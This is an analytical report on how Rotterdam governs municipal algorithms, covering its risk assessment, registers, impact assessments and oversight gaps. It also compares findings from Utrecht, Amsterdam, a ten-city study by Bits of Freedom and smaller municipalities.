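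The report's criticism is more convincing than its praise, because its authors had little to gain from exaggerating failures in their own work, whereas the verdict that the DEDA "works well" comes partly from the person in charge of it. Some of the criticism could still benefit the second line, since the report asks for at least two algorithm experts when the city planned to appoint one.

The authors interviewed 22 people, usually by video call for half an hour to an hour. They had no time to record and transcribe the conversations, so they took notes and spoke to more people. They also used emails and internal documents. For each part of the governance, they asked separately whether it existed on paper, whether staff carried it out and whether it had the intended effect. For example, Rotterdam had training material, but nobody had given a course, and many of the people invited to seven round-table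 meetings did not turn up.

### Three questions about risk

Rotterdam oversees algorithm applications, meaning an algorithm together with its data, result and impact. A fixed calculation in Excel that ranks residents for an energy allowance can be an algorithm application, but Excel itself is not, because people use it for all sorts of purposes.

Officials sort applications with the Algorithm Risk Assessment (ARA), which has three questions:

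- Is it impossible to explain the algorithm fully and briefly to an average Rotterdammer?
- Does the municipality act on the result without a human assessing it first?
- Is it conceivable that the application will lead the municipality to treat residents or businesses unjustly?

A single "yes" makes an application high-risk, and the department then has to carry out an IAMA. The benefits software in the invented town would be high-risk because the town could easily stop someone's benefit by mistake, even if the alderman could explain the score and an official read each file before calling anyone in.

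One interviewee pointed out that it is almost as easy to imagine some injustice for any other application, and also asked who the average Rotterdammer was and how much one had to explain. Officials nevertheless rated 18 applications low-risk and only seven high-risk. They were probably judging whether an injustice was likely enough to worry about, rather than answering the question on the form.

Human assessment was just as hard to define. "Rechten voor Rotterdammers" ("rights for Rotterdammers") is a tool that helps residents apply for financial support. A resident fills in a questionnaire, receives a result and decides whether to apply. An official then approves or rejects the application. The human assessment could be the resident's answers, the resident's decision or the official's decision. One could also argue that there is none, because no second person reviews the answers before the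 tool produces its result. Only this last interpretation would make the tool high-risk on the second question. The evaluators could not reconstruct the reasoning of the officials who had filled in the ARA.

Another interviewee warned that an official who slavishly follows an algorithm's suggestions provides no human intervention. Wieringa and colleagues recommended that the ARA ask about meaningful intervention, that the city write a short manual, and that officials briefly record the reasons for their answers.

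### What Rotterdam had registered

In July 2023 the internal register had 33 entries, all incomplete. Of these, 25 were for applications with a risk rating, four were for applications that officials knew too little about to rate, and four were for applications that had been out of use for at least a year. Only six entries were public. The city had originally meant its public register for high-risk applications, but five of the six were low-risk, so residents could look up only one of the seven high-risk applications.

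The algorithm experts thought the register covered only a small part of what the city used. An early survey had asked for "smart algorithms" and found about twenty. Purchased software and simple decision trees were probably missing. As in Wieringa's earlier fieldwork, many staff did not know they worked with an algorithm, so they had no reason to report one.

Rotterdam hoped to discover new applications through its Data Usage Boards, meetings in which specialists in privacy, security and other fields advise on new uses of data. But departments could choose whether to hold these meetings, and the team that built many of the city's algorithms hardly knew about them.

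Departments had completed four IAMAs, mostly for applications that were already in use. Participants generally found them helpful, and developers said the discussion helped them justify continuing with an algorithm or stopping. But one participant found the IAMA little more than a pleasant chat, and process owners often sent a project leader instead of attending. Nobody systematically checked whether departments carried out the actions they had agreed on.

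### Who was responsible

Process owners were supposed to decide what made an algorithm good enough, but they often knew too little to do so, and developers then had to set the standard. One developer said that a model should at least do better than random selection, but did not know whether "good enough" should depend on the cost or on how the intrusion compared with the gain. Fest and colleagues had heard much the same from data staff elsewhere. Some interviewees also felt that departments had often decided to use an algorithm before seriously considering whether they could do without one.

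Another gap was that Rotterdam was not yet using the purchasing terms for algorithms it had helped a consortium write. The experts were adapting the terms so that suppliers of high-risk applications would have to cooperate with an IAMA, but they had not decided when it should take place. If officials did it before choosing a supplier, they might have to repeat it with every bidder, but if they waited until afterwards, the city might be unable to change the product's basic design.

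The third line existed mainly on paper. The governance document named the wrong audit department. The right one, Concern Audit, had no defined task and had looked only at algorithms that mattered for the annual accounts since the governance began. Under the design, an outside Algorithm Advisory Board was also supposed to check the IAMAs, but the board saw itself as an adviser and was willing to look at a sample at most. The city's website wrongly called the board a supervisor, which may be why the ombudsman took it for one. The board's chair pointed out that correcting this raised the question of who the supervisor was.

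These weaknesses caused problems as Rotterdam received more and more Woo requests about algorithms. The team that handled the requests lacked technical knowledge and relied on data scientists, who then had less time to develop new algorithms. Departments did not know what they could release and were afraid to publish. They often submitted documents to their directors first, although the procedure did not require it. Wieringa and colleagues thought that fear might also discourage staff from taking responsibility, which made it harder to reply on time. In one case, according to the advisory board, it became clear that a city process used an algorithm only after a Woo request.

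The board also advised Rotterdam to give residents a clearer role in designing algorithms. The city replied that its own staff first had to become more aware of the subject. Starting with staff is understandable, but their training had not begun, so residents had to wait.

### What the city did with the advice

Wieringa and colleagues put awareness first because most other measures depend on staff recognising an algorithm. They also proposed contact persons for algorithms within the departments, more capacity for the central experts and stricter follow-up of IAMAs. A steering group of three managers discussed the proposals in June 2023, before the report was finished.

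The steering group supported more capacity for the experts, but the city was cutting staff. It thought the contact persons might fit into a wider digital programme. The group had already decided that someone should check high-risk register entries every six months and low-risk ones every year, but the city still had to organise these checks.

The steering group rejected two of the authors' other suggestions. The first was that the advisory board could belong to a parallel "three lines of learning", in which it would help the city improve. The steering group took the board out of the three lines altogether, because the board was an external committee. The second was to describe the data protection officer's role more explicitly, but the steering group considered the existing description sufficient.

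The most important decision was who would oversee the first two lines. The report's preferred solution was a separate chief officer for algorithms, although it questioned whether this was realistic during the cuts. The steering group instead gave the task to the Data Office and asked the chief data officer for a proposal on checking IAMAs. This is a weak solution, because the Data Office could probably not force a department to change anything. The report describes it as a coordinating and advisory body without a mandate. One interviewee also expected the algorithm governance to move into the Data Office, which would then oversee a system it ran.

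The evaluation reached a forum outside the administration. Gemeente Rotterdam wrote in a letter of April 2024 that it had shared the evaluation with the council on 8 September 2023, in response to questions from the data protection authority.

### Rotterdam after the evaluation

The city's audit office returned to the subject in 2024 at the council's request. Its criticism was much milder than in its first report of 2021, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*. Bagchi reports in *AVG Onderzoek* (2025) that the office still identified at least sixty highly advanced and possibly risky algorithms. The internal register of July 2023 had just over half as many entries, most of them low-risk. The two counts may use different definitions, but the experts were evidently right that they were missing a lot.

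In October 2025 the city submitted a new framework to the council, set out in Versteeg's *Rotterdams Algoritmekader 2025-2028* (2025). It keeps the ARA, the registers and the IAMA for high-risk applications. An application now counts as high-risk if it could have a major impact on the city, its residents or its staff, for instance because it affects human rights or makes decisions automatically. This test is easier to apply than asking whether an injustice is conceivable, although officials still have to decide what counts as major. Departments must also always consider doing without an algorithm, which addresses one of the complaints from 2023.

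The framework does not cover algorithms that only look up, register, summarise or visualise data. These exceptions should keep the register manageable, but they would probably also exclude the neighbourhood dashboard that Fest and colleagues describe, even though the data team feared it could be misused. Privacy rules and other frameworks could still apply.

Rotterdam still had to address several problems from 2023. Versteeg says officials had yet to write some guidance, including on what the city requires of suppliers, who has which role, and how a lawyer handling a Woo request knows whom to ask. Practice may have improved without it, but Wieringa and colleagues had already complained that the city did a great deal and recorded little of it, which made its work depend on a few people.

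### Utrecht and the ten largest cities

Utrecht's audit office published an investigation in December 2025. The research bureau PBLQ spoke to municipal staff and examined five high-impact algorithms, according to Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Persbericht Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025). Unlike the Rotterdam evaluators, PBLQ's researchers had not helped to run the system they were judging.

Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Rapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes'* reports that internal guidelines were used inconsistently, that staff mostly failed to follow up and monitor risks, and that the council was informed only in broad outline. The audit office called for more central direction, thorough training and clear agreements about what the council should be told. It also wanted the city's ethical assessment, Uthiek, to be less optional.

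Wieringa and colleagues had made the same complaint about the IAMA. Utrecht University developed the IAMA, and Uthiek came out of the city's cooperation with Utrecht Data School. Both tools make officials discuss an algorithm but do not ensure that anyone acts on the result. The similarity between the two cities' findings may therefore partly reflect a weakness in this kind of tool. It also makes the Rotterdam findings more credible, because outsiders found much the same problems elsewhere.

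For a November 2025 report by the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom, Bagchi studied the ten largest municipalities from outside, using the national register, public documents and news reports. Bagchi also sent each municipality a Woo request for its impact assessments and bias analyses. The research focused on algorithms used in welfare or law enforcement to detect fraud or profile people by risk.

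Eight of the ten missed the legal deadline for a decision. This fits what Rotterdam's staff had said about Woo requests two years earlier, but algorithms may not be the only cause of the delays. Bits of Freedom found in 2022 that municipalities took too long to respond when residents asked to see their own data.

Bagchi concluded that municipalities regularly lacked a legal basis for using an algorithm, and that some impact assessments were missing or too limited. Most of the algorithms were fairly simple and rule-based, and supported an official's work. Bits of Freedom, which campaigns on privacy, chose the most intrusive uses, so these findings do not apply to municipal algorithms in general. But the gaps do extend to cases where a mistake can seriously harm someone.

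The cities also differed widely in what they published. At the time of the research, Rotterdam had 18 entries in the national register, far fewer than Amsterdam, Utrecht or The Hague. Almere had one, and Breda and Nijmegen had none. Yet in 2024 the investigative outlet Follow the Money had revealed that Breda used dragnet methods to look for fraud and organised crime in deprived neighbourhoods. Breda had no legal basis for this and ignored the advice of its data protection officer. Nearly all the cities used parking checks and automatic face recognition for passports, but only some had registered them.

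Bagchi wants to make registration compulsory and require municipalities to publish their impact assessments. Such a duty might have helped in Breda, because the city knew it was using an algorithm. It would help less where staff do not realise they are using one, which was the main problem in Rotterdam.

Amsterdam had a different problem. In 2023 its audit office, responding to the development of Slimme Check ("smart check"), an algorithm that helped staff look for welfare fraud, reported that the city had a framework for managing algorithms. But the city's executive did not make the hard decisions about whether to use certain algorithms at all, which the audit office regarded as political choices. Amsterdam eventually stopped using Slimme Check because the risk of discrimination was too high. In Rotterdam, too, difficult choices had fallen to people who were not supposed to make them.

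### Katwijk and IJsselstein

Dialogic carried out audit studies in several municipalities, including Katwijk and IJsselstein, which are much smaller than Rotterdam. It examined where they used algorithms and AI, what the risks were and how well they had prepared. In the 2026 interview about this work, the researcher Laura Smulders said that organisation was a bigger challenge than technology. She said it was often unclear who owned an algorithm, and that a municipality became vulnerable if knowledge and responsibility lay with a few enthusiasts. Rotterdam's advisory board had also warned against relying on a single algorithm expert.

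Smulders gave no figures for either town and spoke about municipalities in general, so the interview is weaker evidence than Utrecht's audit, but it does suggest that small municipalities share these problems. Smulders thought they could be "smart followers" of larger ones, which resembles Wieringa's advice to beginners to watch before they act. But Smulders argued that a municipality cannot do nothing, because it will encounter algorithms through suppliers and joint arrangements anyway.

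### Debate in Rotterdam's council

Researchers have also examined how Rotterdam's council discussed data-driven technology in welfare between 2016 and 2023. They used text-analysis software to search thousands of pages of agendas, minutes, motions and written questions, then read a selection closely. They found that there was little debate, that most of it followed incidents, and that councillors tended to discuss the technical, ethical, legal and political sides of a system separately.

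Wieringa and colleagues appear to disagree, since they describe much political attention and regular questions from councillors. But their interviewees also said that the city concentrated on damage control and explaining itself afterwards. Responsibility was also scattered in the council, where one committee dealt with algorithm governance, another with digital inclusion, and others with algorithms in their own fields, such as care. A single question could involve three aldermen. Process owners often passed council questions to algorithm experts, who had no direct contact with councillors, and it was sometimes unclear who had the final say on the answer.

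The council study may underestimate how much the council debated algorithms. The researchers collected documents from the full council and its committees for work and income, but most questions about algorithms went to the committee for administration and finance. Even so, more debate would not have solved the whole problem, because in July 2023 councillors could find only six applications in the city's public register.
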